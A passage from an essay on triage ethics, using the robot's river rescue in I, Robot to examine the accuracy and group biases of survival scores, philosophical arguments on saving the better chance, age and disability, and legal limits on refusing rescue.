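| Keller and colleagues | 15,122 with COVID-19, on ventilators | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Sherak and colleagues | 2,648 with COVID-19, in hospital | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Sherak and colleagues | 75,601 in intensive care, 2014–2015 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In all three COVID-19 groups, age predicted death better than the SOFA score, which combines six measurements of organ failure. In the earlier patients, SOFA predicted death better than age. A machine's predictions could also become less accurate in a new emergency if its training data came from a different kind.

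Sorting people into tiers predicted survival less well than using the exact score. In Keller and colleagues' data, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.54 when they used tiers, because everyone in a tier is tied. The cut-offs also overstated the risk of death. Many plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive, but only 33% of the COVID-19 patients with scores that high in Sherak and colleagues' study died.

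*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) shows that SOFA predicts deaths less accurately when age is left out. The study covered 7,660 people on life support, nine-tenths of them with COVID-19. In the hospitals where the researchers checked their model, SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 and 14% of those over 80 would die. In fact, 5% and 31% died. Adding age raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.62, which would still put more than a third of pairs in the wrong order. Many states had removed age from their plans after guidance from federal civil rights officials, so part of this inaccuracy resulted from a deliberate choice.

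START also has a mixed record. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a systematic review, describes a 2015 American study of 100 injured patients in which START put 12% in too urgent a category and 33% in one that was not urgent enough. Only 13.8% of the patients who should have been tagged red were, though nobody was wrongly tagged black. By contrast, *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* reports that after a real train crash, many people were tagged as more urgent than they turned out to be. The same review covers an exercise by Navin's team with 20 actors and 79 mannequins, in which responders got 91.7% of Sacco scores right and 71.0% of START tags. The responders still preferred START and wrongly believed it was more accurate. The exercise tested whether they could apply each method correctly, so it is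 weak evidence about whether the resulting order saves lives.

Machine learning has not clearly solved the problem. Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *ARTEMIS*, built a robot dog that asks people about their symptoms, and trained a neural network to sort them into five levels of urgency. The network was right 74% of the time overall and 99% of the time for the most critical level. But only 0.1% of the usable hospital records, fewer than 300 people, belonged to that level. The team therefore generated artificial patients, each a blend of similar real ones, until all five levels were the same size. If the test cases came from the same pool, the 99% mostly measures how well the network recognises blends of a few hundred people. On a second set of records, containing only vital signs, accuracy fell to 59% overall and 64% for the most critical level.

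ARTEMIS predicts urgency, not chance of survival. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* describes a model that replaces the triage colours with a full ranking, but it also ranks by urgency, based on an estimate of how long each person would live without help. Someone with minutes to live therefore comes first, even if no treatment could save them.

Software that displays a survival chance can also mislead. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* describes a programme that turns a soldier's vital signs into a percentage and uses it to order evacuation among people with the same colour. Its designers trained an early version on 7,200 invented cases. They fixed the scale in advance, with 1–50% for red, 51–99% for yellow and 100% for green. A reading of 45% therefore means "towards the milder end of red", but a medic who saw it on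 a screen could easily misread it as 45 out of 100 such soldiers surviving.

In March 2026, an expert panel of the Society of Critical Care Medicine reviewed the evidence on triage in crowded intensive care units. The panel made no recommendation for or against formal triage tools because it found too little evidence either way (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026, *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults*).

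### Errors that differ between groups

A score can be fairly accurate on average and still consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk of death for some groups. Miller and colleagues examined 95,549 Black and White patients in American intensive care units before the pandemic. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. Among those whom the Pennsylvania plan would have put in the top tier, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of White patients died.

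Sorting patients into tiers magnifies this seemingly small gap. The team had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points to make the odds of death equal in the two groups. In a severe shortage, where only the top tier gets treatment, the unadjusted Pennsylvania cut-off would have wrongly excluded Black patients in 15.6% of their admissions. Part of the cause may be creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to assess kidney function. Its average level is higher in Black patients than in White patients with equal kidney function.

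*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 patients in which SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. By contrast, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* reports no significant racial differences in survival across 3,707 cases of ventilation, after adjusting for age. Sherak and colleagues found SOFA about equally accurate for Black and White patients with COVID-19. However, earlier work on the same patients found that Black patients had 1.5 times the odds of scoring 6 or more, so a cut-off at 6 would still have excluded them more often than White patients.

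Age explains some of the gap, because Black patients tend to become critically ill younger. In the Chicago-area hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied, 20.5% of Black patients' episodes on life support ended in death. SOFA alone predicted 23.6%, and adding age lowered the prediction to 22.7%.

None of these studies measured errors by disability, but some errors are predictable from the scoring rules. A deaf man may not respond to "raise your hand", so START would give him a red tag instead of a yellow one, which moves him up the order. SOFA's score for the brain comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which also tests whether a patient speaks and obeys commands. A woman whose cerebral palsy affects her speech and movement could therefore get extra points even if nothing new is wrong with her brain, which would move her down the order in a pandemic plan. To avoid these errors, a machine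 would need data on what each person can normally do, which it usually can't get at a crash.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Testing a survival forecast gets harder once people act on it. A score might give 100 patients a 10% chance of survival when their true chance with treatment is 40%. If doctors treat them all, about 40 live and the error is obvious. If doctors follow the score and treat none, perhaps two live. The records then show that nearly all patients with this score die, so the forecast looks right, or even too high. Software that learns from those records will rank similar patients even lower.

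Researchers can see this kind of error only where doctors treated people whom a protocol would have turned away. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* applies a French protocol to 225 patients who had received intensive care. Doctors following the protocol would have denied or stopped care for the lowest-priority group, causing 32 avoidable deaths. The freed beds would have served 92 other patients, 60 of whom would have survived, for an estimated net gain of 28 lives. But if a hospital had followed the protocol, its records would have listed those 32 people as too ill to save.

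The pandemic scores can be checked in the same way because the shortages were rarely bad enough to trigger the plans. None of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study put its plan into effect. In Miller and colleagues' data, about half of the patients in Pennsylvania's lowest tier left hospital alive.

Even ordinary hospital records contain some of this distortion, because doctors and families often agree to limit treatment when the outlook seems poor. In Miller and colleagues' study, White patients had such limits more often than Black patients, which alone could have created a racial gap in survival. The gap remained when the team repeated the analysis with only the patients who received full treatment.

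The film's 11% figure for Sarah is untestable in the same way. It was her chance of surviving if the robot went to her, and the robot didn't, so her drowning doesn't confirm the estimate. Designers of a real system can at least keep separate records for people nobody tried to save and for failed rescues, and leave the first group out of the data used to set later survival estimates.

### How error changes the order

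Even unbiased estimates of survival have a margin of error, and its effect on a ranking depends on how far apart people's chances are. Suppose two people's true chances are 45% and 11%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 15 percentage points, meaning that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 15 points of the truth. The standard error of the gap between the estimates is √(15² + 15²), or about 21 points, so the true gap of 34 points is 1.6 times as large. If the errors are normally distributed, the system ranks the two people in the wrong order about 5% of the time. If their true chances are 45% and 40%, the gap is only about a quarter of its standard error, and the order is wrong about 41% of the time.

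If the robot misjudges how cold the river is, its survival estimates for both people will be wrong in the same direction, and much of the error will cancel out when it compares them. But an error that affects only one of them, such as a tendency to underestimate trapped children's chances of survival, will not cancel out.

When two people have similar chances of survival, ranking mistakes are common but each one does little harm to the expected number of survivors. Choosing someone with a 40% chance over someone with a 45% chance lowers the chance of saving a life by 5 percentage points, so being wrong 41% of the time loses about two lives in every hundred such choices. With chances of 45% and 11%, each mistake lowers it by 34 points but happens so seldom that the average loss is again about two lives in a hundred. A designer who considers only expected survivors therefore has no special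 reason to worry about near-ties. The person with the 40% chance might see it differently, since a ranking that is wrong 41% of the time is not much better than a coin toss.

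## Should the person with the better chance be saved first?

Some philosophers think a rescuer should toss a coin between someone with a 45% chance of survival and someone with a 40% chance, even if the estimates are perfect. A few would toss a coin however large the gap. We can test that view on the crash by assuming that Spooner and Sarah are strangers to the robot, that neither has said anything, and that their chances of survival are exactly 45% and 11% if rescued and zero otherwise.

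Utilitarians would save the person with the better chance first, because doing so saves more lives. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, imagine two patients who need the last ventilator, one with a 90% chance of recovery and one with 10%. A hospital that treats people like the first will save nine out of ten, compared with one out of ten if it treats people like the second. Likewise, in a hundred crashes like the one in the film, robots would save 45 people on average if they always went to the person with the better chance, compared with 11 if they always went to the other.

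The same reasoning applies once a rescue is under way. Savulescu and colleagues reject "first come, first served", and would move a ventilator from a patient with a poor outlook to a later arrival with a better one. So a robot already swimming towards Sarah should turn back when it notices Spooner, unless the detour would mean he no longer had the better chance. They argue that a society that departs from utilitarianism should know what it loses by doing so, but they don't claim that utilitarianism is the whole of ethics. In a hundred such crashes, tossing a coin would save 17 fewer people than always choosing the person with the better chance, and always choosing the person with the worse chance would save 34 fewer.

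### What people might agree to in advance

Another argument for the same policy is based on each person's own interests. Suppose someone will be in a crash like this one and is equally likely to be in either car. If the robot always saves the person with the better chance, this person survives only if they are in Spooner's position (50%) and the rescue succeeds (45%), so their overall chance of survival is 22.5%. The table compares other policies, including a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance of being picked is proportional to their survival chance. Spooner's chance of being picked is then 45 / (45 + 11), or about 80%.

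| Policy | Robot goes to Spooner | Spooner lives | Sarah lives | Someone equally likely to be either lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the better chance | 100% | 45% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Weighted lottery | 80% | 36% | 2% | 19% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 14% |
| Lottery that equalises survival | 20% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Always save the worse chance | 0% | 0% | 11% | 5.5% |

Anyone who simply wants to live should choose the first policy. The political philosopher John Rawls made this kind of thought experiment famous by imagining people who choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in newborn intensive care, notes that many people think the veil favours the worst off. A cautious person who feared being Sarah might therefore pick the lottery that gives both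 victims 9%, but they would then be more likely to die than under the first policy.

John Taurek's paper *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) began the modern debate, and he is famous for preferring a coin toss to saving the greater number. But he found little to object to if people who buy a rescue boat together agree to save the greater number before anyone knows who will need it. He accepted that they might all agree to this rule because it gives each of them the best chance of benefiting from the boat.

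The argument depends heavily on the words "equally likely". Suppose someone expects to be the person with the worse chance in a proportion p of such crashes. Always saving the person with the better chance gives them a survival chance of 45% × (1 − p), while a coin toss gives them half of that plus half of 11% × p. The coin toss gives them a higher chance of survival once p exceeds 45/56, or about 80%. Someone with failing lungs might have the worse chance in every crash, and so would have no selfish reason to sign.

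Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, points out that a choice made behind a veil of ignorance is a hypothetical decision in a hypothetical situation. It may show what an impartial person would want, but it does not show that the people in the water have authorised anything.

### Taurek's coin

In Taurek's main example, a rescuer has enough of a drug to save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, giving each of the six a 50% chance. If someone objects that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer five deaths. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, quotes Taurek as caring about "the loss to the individual, not the loss of the individual".

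Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, gave the best-known reply: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek would deny this, so Lawlor looks instead at the examples that make Taurek's view attractive. In one of them, David owns the drug, and telling him to give it to the five seems outrageous because it is his and he would die without it. If all six had found the drug in a first-aid kit in the wilderness, David might well see the force of five lives against one. A rescuer who risks nothing either way, such as the robot in the river, has less excuse than David for ignoring the numbers.

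Lawlor then asks how Taurek should choose between two people with unequal chances. Smith and Jones are drowning, and a rescuer has a 10% chance of saving Smith or a 20% chance of saving Jones. Going to Jones is better for Jones and worse for Smith. If an outcome can only be better for someone, and not better overall, the rescuer has no reason to prefer Jones and should toss a coin. The same reasoning applies to Spooner and Sarah.

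But a coin toss may not treat them equally. It gives each the same chance of a rescue attempt, but Spooner still has a 22.5% chance of living and Sarah 5.5%. To equalise their chances of living, the robot would have to go to Sarah four times out of five, for the perverse reason that she is harder to save. Lawlor discusses an even less reasonable method, in which the rescuer ties bricks to his feet before swimming to Jones, so that Jones's chance falls to 10% as well. Lawlor defends Taurek on the grounds that Taurek was answering one question about one drug, not proposing a general rule that chances must be equal. That defence is fair to Taurek, but it means that his followers need a separate reason for thinking that fairness requires equal attempts here.

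### Comparing claims one at a time

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon wanted to justify saving the greater number without adding up lives as utilitarians do, so they compare people's claims in pairs. Suppose A is in one sinking boat, B and C are in another, and a rescuer can reach only one boat. A's and B's claims are equally strong, so they balance. C's claim breaks the tie, and the rescuer should go to B and C.

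Michael Otsuka objected that this argument adds claims together after all. If we compare people one by one, A ties with B and A ties with C, and nothing breaks either tie. C's claim can break the tie between A and B only if we count it together with B's. Henning finds this objection convincing, as does Brooks (2002) in *Saving the Greatest Number*.

Kamm also argues that it is equally bad if A alone dies or B alone dies, and worse if B and C die than if B alone dies. So it is worse if B and C die than if A alone dies. Iwao Hirose defended this version by arguing that neither step combines people's claims. The first treats A and B alike, and the second relies only on the fact that saving C as well is better for C and worse for nobody. Brooks replies that the argument compares the real options with an imaginary one, since the rescuer can't save B without C.

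Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, suggests looking at complaints. If a rescuer saves one stranger and lets three drown, each of the three can ask why the rescuer let three people die to save that stranger but would not let one die to save her. Henning would have the people in danger vote. Each has a right to a say because each has a life at stake, and if votes count equally and everyone votes for their own rescue, the boat goes to the larger group.

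Most of these arguments don't apply to the crash, because it has one person on each side. Spooner has no companion whose claim could break the tie. Pummer's complaint doesn't support saving him, since only one life is lost if Sarah is saved. The vote would be one against one, unless Spooner voted for Sarah. Otsuka's objection doesn't apply either, because there is nothing to combine. The choice now depends on the strength of each person's claim, which depends on how we measure it. Spooner and Sarah have equal claims if we measure what each stands to lose, which is a life, but Spooner's is about four times as strong if we measure how much the rescuer can do for them.

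The second measure seems more plausible in extreme cases. Someone whom no rescue could save has no claim to an attempt, and it would be strange if their claim jumped to full strength once their chance of survival reached 0.01%. But a claim that grows with the chance of success also favours people who are already lucky, and deontologists have reason to be uneasy about that.

Kamm's argument in steps can be adapted to unequal chances, and it arguably works better there. Compare three things that the robot could do:

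- It swims to Sarah, who has an 11% chance.
- It swims to Spooner with bricks tied to its feet, which cuts his chance to 11%.
- It swims to Spooner without the bricks, which leaves his chance at 45%.

Swimming to Sarah and swimming to Spooner with bricks tied to the robot's feet seem equally good, because they offer equal chances to people who matter equally. Leaving the bricks behind is better for Spooner and no worse for Sarah, who gets no help whenever the robot swims to Spooner. So swimming to Spooner without bricks is better than swimming to Sarah. Brooks's complaint about imaginary options does not apply, because the robot really could tie bricks to its feet.

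A follower of Taurek can still deny that the person with the better chance should be saved first. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician is usually still torn after the orchestra offers a slightly higher salary. Similarly, a rescuer might have no reason to prefer either Spooner or Sarah, and still have none when Spooner's chance goes up. This is easier to believe if his chance rises from 11% to 12% than if it rises to 45%. In *Probabilities in tragic choices*, Rivera-López holds that the problems of unequal numbers and unequal chances have similar structures, and concludes that some form of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, is the more promising guide to unequal chances.

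### Improving one person's chance

*Save the Five* tries to convince Taurek's followers from a premise they should already accept: if we can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else, we should. Suppose six people are about to be stranded, one on a small island and five on a big one. A die has decided who will be alone, and a rescuer must send the only ship before learning the result.

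Suppose the rescuer first chooses a plan for just one of the six, Alex. Saving him only if his number came up gives him a one-in-six chance, while saving him only if it did not gives him five in six. The second plan is clearly better. If the rescuer could make this choice separately for each of the six people, there would be 2⁶, or 64, possible plans. Any plan that leaves someone with one chance in six could be changed to give that person five in six without affecting the others. The only plan that cannot be improved in this way gives everyone five in six, and it amounts to sending the ship to the big island.

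A real rescuer has only two of the 64 plans available, and could say that this makes a difference. *Save the Five* argues that it would be odd if removing the other 62 plans, which nobody wanted anyway, made saving the five optional when it had been required.

A better reply for followers of Taurek is that everything changes once the rescuer knows who is on which island. But it is hard to say what the rescuer would have to know. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order surely can't matter, and a name or a photograph does not seem to matter much more. *Save the Five* allows that deep knowledge of the six people's lives might make a difference, but people who rescue strangers don't have it. A rescue machine with data on a casualty's pulse, position and injuries is hardly better informed about their life. Pummer similarly sees no basis for favouring the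 one when a rescuer knows only that three strangers are drowning a mile to the west and one a mile to the east.

To adapt the argument to the crash, we can imagine that a coin toss decides who is in which car. Before the toss, each person has a 22.5% chance of survival if the robot will go to the car that is easier to open, and a 5.5% chance if it will go to the other. So the robot should go to the car that is easier to open, whoever is inside. If Sarah's chance is low only because her door jammed, this seems a good argument for leaving her, even though doing so is terrible.

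The argument is much weaker when the difference in chances comes from the people themselves. A man with failing lungs never had an equal chance of being the stronger patient, so the ranking never improved his prospects. It also affects him, because it improves other people's chances by always putting them ahead of him. The argument therefore supports ranking people by the luck of the accident more strongly than ranking them by their health.

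### Weighted lotteries

Lawlor thinks that saving a life and giving everyone a chance both have moral value, and that either can outweigh the other. The rescuer should toss a coin if the chance of saving Smith is 19.9% and the chance of saving Jones is 20%, but should go straight to Jones if the chances are 0.01% and 99.99%. A gap of 45% to 11% lies between these cases, and Lawlor gives no formula for it.

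A machine that applies this idea through a fixed cutoff may have no clear instruction when three people need rescue. Suppose it tosses a coin whenever two people's chances are within ten percentage points of each other, and three people in the water have chances of 45%, 38% and 31%. It would toss a coin between the first and second, and between the second and third, but would always choose the first over the third. Pummer describes a similar difficulty for theories that let many smaller harms outweigh one larger harm only if the harms are close enough in size.

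A weighted lottery doesn't need a cutoff, because each person's chance of being picked changes smoothly with their chance of survival. According to *Absolute fairness and weighted lotteries* (2024), these lotteries are meant to be fair both in how people's claims are treated relative to one another and in how many claims the rescuer satisfies in total. Saunders defends them against objections from Scanlon and Hirose in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*.

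Most of this debate is about how many people are on each side. A rescuer choosing between one person and five can roll a die, saving the one person on a 1 and the five on any other number. Those odds have a natural explanation, since each of the six people has one number on the die. But giving Spooner and Sarah equal shares would make the odds 50 to 50, so odds of 80 to 20 need a different justification.

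Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, offers an idea that could supply one. Extra survival chance may matter less morally the more of it a person already has, so that raising someone from 0% to 10% does more good than raising someone from 35% to 45%. To see how this could work, let w be the probability that the robot goes to Spooner. Spooner's chance of living is then 0.45w, and Sarah's is 0.11(1 − w). If a chance is worth exactly its size, the total is greatest when w = 1, which is the utilitarian ranking. If a chance is worth its square root, the robot should maximise

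√(0.45w) + √(0.11(1 − w)),

which is greatest when w / (1 − w) = 45 / 11. That is exactly the weighted lottery. If a chance is worth its logarithm, which gives still more importance to the first few points, the best value of w is one half, and the robot should toss a coin. The three policies can therefore be seen as one formula with different views about how quickly extra chances lose their value. Nothing in the mathematics favours the square root, so the neat 80 to 20 is no more than one point on a scale.

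The lottery would also save fewer people. In a hundred crashes, it would send the robot to Sarah about 20 times, saving two girls but losing nine men who would otherwise have lived, a net loss of about seven lives. Each girl in Sarah's position would get a 2% chance of living instead of none. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* objects that a lottery of this kind shows the disadvantaged person only negligible respect, and that rescuers should distribute actual rescues rather than chances of rescue. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, goes further and argues that proportional lotteries fail to treat people with equal respect. Lawlor, who is otherwise sympathetic, points out that a lottery between one person and a million could select the one.

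These objections are much weaker when the chances are close. If one person has a 45% chance of survival and the other has 40%, tossing a coin loses 2.5 more lives per hundred such choices than always picking correctly. A machine that misjudges the order 41% of the time already loses about two of those lives, so the coin toss would lose only one extra life in roughly two hundred choices. That seems a small loss for giving both people an equal chance of being saved first.

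### Should age count?

Saving the most lives is one version of the utilitarian aim. Savulescu and colleagues hold that a rescuer should also count how many years each patient is likely to live if saved. They would prefer a younger patient only because younger people usually have longer to live, and would choose an older patient who was likely to outlive a younger one.

If Spooner has 40 years left and Sarah has 70, trying to save Spooner produces 0.45 × 40 = 18 expected years of life, and trying to save Sarah produces 0.11 × 70 = 7.7. Someone who thinks Sarah should come first must believe that her survival counts for over four times as much as his (45 / 11 is about 4.1), or that each of her years counts for over 2.3 times as much as each of his.

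The "fair innings" argument might supply such a weight. *COVID-19, disability and the context of healthcare triage in South Africa* lists it among the considerations used in triage policies. The idea is that everyone should have the chance to live a reasonable span, with a childhood, an adulthood and some old age. Someone who dies at 12 has missed most of that span. Priority therefore depends on the years people have already had rather than the years they would gain, so a seriously ill child would come before a healthy pensioner even if both had five years left.

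How much extra weight the fair innings argument gives Sarah depends on how we measure unfairness. Sarah is 12. Suppose Spooner is 35 and a fair innings is 70 years. If a person's claim is proportional to the years they are short of 70, Sarah's survival counts for 1.7 times as much as Spooner's (58 years against 35). If it is instead inversely proportional to the years they have lived, hers counts for 2.9 times as much. Neither is enough to outweigh Spooner's better chance of survival. On the first measure, he would have to be about 56 before the robot should go to Sarah.

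The child would come first if the robot combined the 2.9 with her longer life expectancy, since 2.9 × 70 / 40 is about 5.1, but this arguably counts her youth twice. She would also come first under a strict rule of helping whoever has had the least life, but that rule would require choosing her even if her chance of survival were one in a thousand. So the common feeling that the child should obviously come first can be justified only by a very strong preference for the young or by a reason that has nothing to do with years.

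*Why Kill the Cabin Boy?* rejects any weighting by how long people are likely to live, on the grounds that none of us knows how long that will be. What each of us stands to lose is therefore "the rest of our lives", and someone who wants to go on living suffers the same injustice whether they die at 17 or at 70. This fits how people feel about dying, since few pensioners would agree that they have less to lose. The argument is less convincing when the difference in age is extreme. If a 12-year-old and a 95-year-old had the same chance of survival, many people would think it perverse to choose between them by tossing a coin.

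### The disability objection

A person's chance of survival depends partly on past disadvantage. Someone who has had poor medical care, damp housing or years of dangerous work is likely to enter an emergency with weaker lungs and a weaker heart. Disabled people often have worse health partly because of how others have treated them. A machine that ranks these people low because of their predicted survival disadvantages them again. This can happen even if its design is free of prejudice and its estimates are perfectly accurate, so correcting the scores would not answer the objection.

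*Refined utilitarianism in practice* describes a related complaint, known as "double jeopardy", about health services that adjust years of life for quality. If a year with a disability counts as 0.7 of a year in full health, an operation that gives a disabled patient ten more years counts as giving only seven. Ranking by survival chance does not discount years of life, but it can still leave disabled patients without help.

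Pandemic plans often combined survival with other criteria. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* explains that Ontario's draft plan of 2020 used likelihood of survival to exclude patients with a predicted risk of death above 80%, including people with severe cognitive impairment or advanced neurodegenerative disease. Sarah, whose predicted risk was 89%, would have been excluded. *No protocol and no liability* cites a survey in which 38.5% of American hospital protocols gave lower priority to patients who would need more staff or equipment. For a rescue robot, the equivalent is the time it takes to free someone. A wheelchair user strapped into an adapted car may take twice as long to free as the driver beside her, and a robot that maximises expected lives saved would count that against her even if their injuries were identical.

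Utilitarians reply that disability matters to such a ranking only as evidence of a person's chance of survival, like smoke inhalation or blood loss, and that ignoring it leads to more deaths, including among disabled people. Garber, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post*, tried to support this with a computer model of a full 60-bed German intensive care unit. Under a policy close to German law at the time, which forbade doctors to give one patient's bed to another, 42.9% of treated patients with disabilities or existing illnesses died. When the model reassigned beds to whoever had the best chance of survival, the figure fell to 35.3%. Garber and colleagues conclude that the law harmed the people it was meant to protect.

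That conclusion goes too far, because choosing the healthiest members of any group will lower the death rate among those chosen, whatever happens to the rest. The published averages imply that ranking by survival reduced the number of people with disabilities or illnesses in beds from about 41 to 37, while the number of them who survived rose from about 23 to 24. The number of survivors without such conditions rose more, from about 16 to 19. The simulation shows that reassigning beds could save more people overall, and perhaps slightly more people who were already ill. But it provides very little evidence about disabled people in particular, because nine-tenths of the group with disabilities or illnesses had common illnesses such as high blood pressure or diabetes, not disabilities.

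A common compromise is to count only short-term survival, meaning whether the person will live through this emergency. The German law, which the country's constitutional court has since voided, took this approach. It prevents a man with Down's syndrome from losing his place because he may die at 60, or a paralysed woman from losing hers because someone thinks her life is worth less. But it doesn't protect people whose disability lowers their short-term chances, such as someone with a muscle disease that already makes breathing difficult. A lottery weighted by chance of survival would give them some chance of being picked. If one person had a 30% chance of survival and the other had 45%, the first would be picked 40% of the time. On average, six more people would die in every hundred such choices than if the person with the better chance were always picked.

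Savulescu and colleagues suggest another reason for restraint that even a utilitarian could accept. A rule against discrimination may do more good overall than ranking each case by its expected benefit, even though it loses some lives. This is an empirical question. People who expect a rescue service to put them last may hide their conditions from it or refuse to support it, and a model of a single crash or hospital ward would leave out these effects.

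The short-term limit also has an awkward consequence for Sarah. If a machine is barred from counting the years a disabled adult is likely to lose, it is also barred from counting the 70 years a child stands to gain, so it would compare only the 45% and 11% chances of survival.

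## Can people refuse rescue or give their place to someone else?

In *I, Robot*, leaving Sarah and rescuing Spooner against his wishes need different justifications. A rescuer can cite another person's need as the reason for leaving someone who wants help, but rescuing someone who doesn't want help requires a justification for physically handling them at all.

### When patients want help and doctors withhold it

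Triage routinely overrides the wish to be saved. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* explains why this need not wrong anyone, even if each person in danger has a right to be rescued. A rescuer who can save only one of two people fulfils the duty by saving either. The other person has no complaint, because the rescuer cannot be obliged to save both, but both could complain if the rescuer did nothing. The rescuer can still choose for a bad reason. On this account, someone who saves a white victim because she is white does not violate the black victim's right to rescue, but does disrespect the black victim and may violate a separate right against discrimination.

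If a patient's heart stops, hospital staff normally attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) unless the patient, or someone who speaks for them, has agreed to a do-not-resuscitate order. In 2020, American hospitals debated whether doctors could write these orders without anyone's agreement. Ciaffa (2021) examines the proposals in *The Ethics of Unilateral Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders for COVID-19 Patients*. The broadest, which Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago and several other institutions discussed in March, would have covered every COVID-19 patient, whatever the patient wanted. Its supporters hoped to keep staff from catching the virus before the expected surge, and they doubted that CPR would still work after the minutes it took to put on protective clothing. No American acute-care hospital had adopted the proposal when Ciaffa wrote. Ciaffa objects that it would have denied CPR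 to young, otherwise healthy patients as well as to the dying.

Milder versions spread widely. Doctors at the University of Washington proposed that a group of clinicians, including at least two physicians, could write a do-not-resuscitate order if they judged CPR "medically inappropriate". They would seek the family's assent but would not need it. The Catholic Health Association adopted this almost word for word. Guidelines from the University of Pennsylvania let clinicians consider the danger to staff when making the same judgment. Their publishers say hundreds of hospitals have used them.

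Ciaffa objects that these policies blur two reasons for withholding treatment. One is futility: CPR has practically no chance of helping this patient. A doctor may withhold futile treatment even if every other bed is empty. The other is scarcity: CPR might help, but other patients need the staff and equipment more. Ciaffa would accept scarcity as a reason only once a hospital has formally moved to crisis rules. The Washington statement made futility look more common than it was by citing a study from Wuhan in which one of 32 ventilated patients survived. In a later study from Atlanta, 53.3% of ventilated patients lived to leave hospital.

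Sarah's 11% chance of survival was poor, but rescuing her was not futile. If she had been alone in the river, nobody would have defended a robot that let her drown. The robot's only reason to leave her was that Spooner also needed help, so it matters a great deal whether he could remove that reason by refusing rescue. Scarcity also cannot justify forcing help on him, because his refusal leaves more help for others.

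### What makes a refusal binding?

Australian Emergency Law (2016) explains that in Australia, touching a person without their consent or another lawful excuse is battery, which is both a crime and a civil wrong. Eburn (2019), a legal scholar writing on the same blog, applies this to a first aider whose patient insists on being left alone. Forcing treatment on a competent adult is battery, even if it helps them. Calling an ambulance against their wishes is not battery, because it involves no touching, and neither is tapping someone's arm to ask whether they are all right. By the same reasoning, a drone could photograph a casualty who waves it away and report their location, but a machine that pulled them out of a car against their wishes would need a lawful excuse.

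A refusal of treatment binds the rescuer only if the person has capacity, is informed, and meant the decision to cover the situation that has arisen. Courts presume that adults have capacity. They test it by asking whether the person could understand the nature and effects of the decision when making it, not whether it was wise.

If a casualty cannot communicate, the law of necessity allows a rescuer to do whatever is reasonable in the casualty's best interests, unless it goes against wishes the rescuer knows about. Eburn therefore rejects the common first-aid teaching that patients who refused help give "implied consent" once they pass out, since losing consciousness does not mean they have changed their minds.

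Yet Eburn thinks that the first aider should usually treat this patient, because few people who refuse help mean to refuse it even if they are dying. Some do not want to be a nuisance, do not realise how ill they are, or are worried about who will collect the children from school. Others prefer to wait for the ambulance, but that does not mean they would rather die than accept a first aider's help. Once such a patient collapses, the refusal no longer fits the circumstances. A clear decision recorded beforehand is different, and a Canadian doctor was sued for giving blood to a woman who had rejected it in advance, even though the blood saved her life.

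These rules are hard to apply at the roadside. Another Australian Emergency Law (2016) post notes that first aiders usually cannot tell whether a refusal of life-saving treatment is valid. Eburn expects that a first aider who forced treatment on someone would probably face no legal consequences, since the police would have to see a public interest in prosecuting, or the patient would have to be angry enough to sue. A more immediate risk is that the patient may lawfully resist with reasonable force, which could include a punch.

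Another post on the blog Australian Emergency Law appears to reach the opposite conclusion about a person trapped in a crashed car. In its example, a motorist in New South Wales considers the local volunteer rescuers incompetent and forbids them to touch him. The post assumes that he is sober, competent and not seriously injured, and concludes that he can neither choose his rescuers nor refuse rescue. The police have powers to clear the road and could direct the volunteers to cut him out. The post also argues that he has no right to decide how the crews spend their time. Waiting for another crew would tie up people and equipment, and might leave a nearby town with less protection against fire.

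This is a lawyer's reading of traffic and emergency statutes, and the post cites no court that has decided the point. The argument also depends on how much of a burden the refusal places on other people. In the river, a man who refuses help leaves the robot with one fewer person to rescue. The public may have an interest in getting Spooner's car off the riverbed, but a crane can do that the next morning. The argument wouldn't justify pulling him out ahead of a girl who is drowning.

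### The captain who would not leave his ship

In *Thames Shipyard & Repair Co. v. United States*, an American appeals court considered whether rescuers may use force on someone who wants to stay in danger. The majority opinion (Campbell, 2003) describes the loss of the Northern Voyager, a 144-foot fishing vessel. On the morning of 2 November 1997, a few miles off Gloucester, Massachusetts, its starboard rudder fell out and water poured into the stern. Captain David Haggerty radioed the US Coast Guard for pumps. Coast Guard crews brought pumps and took off eight of his men, who apparently wanted to leave. Haggerty, the engineer and the first mate stayed to fight the flooding, and two coastguardsmen joined them.

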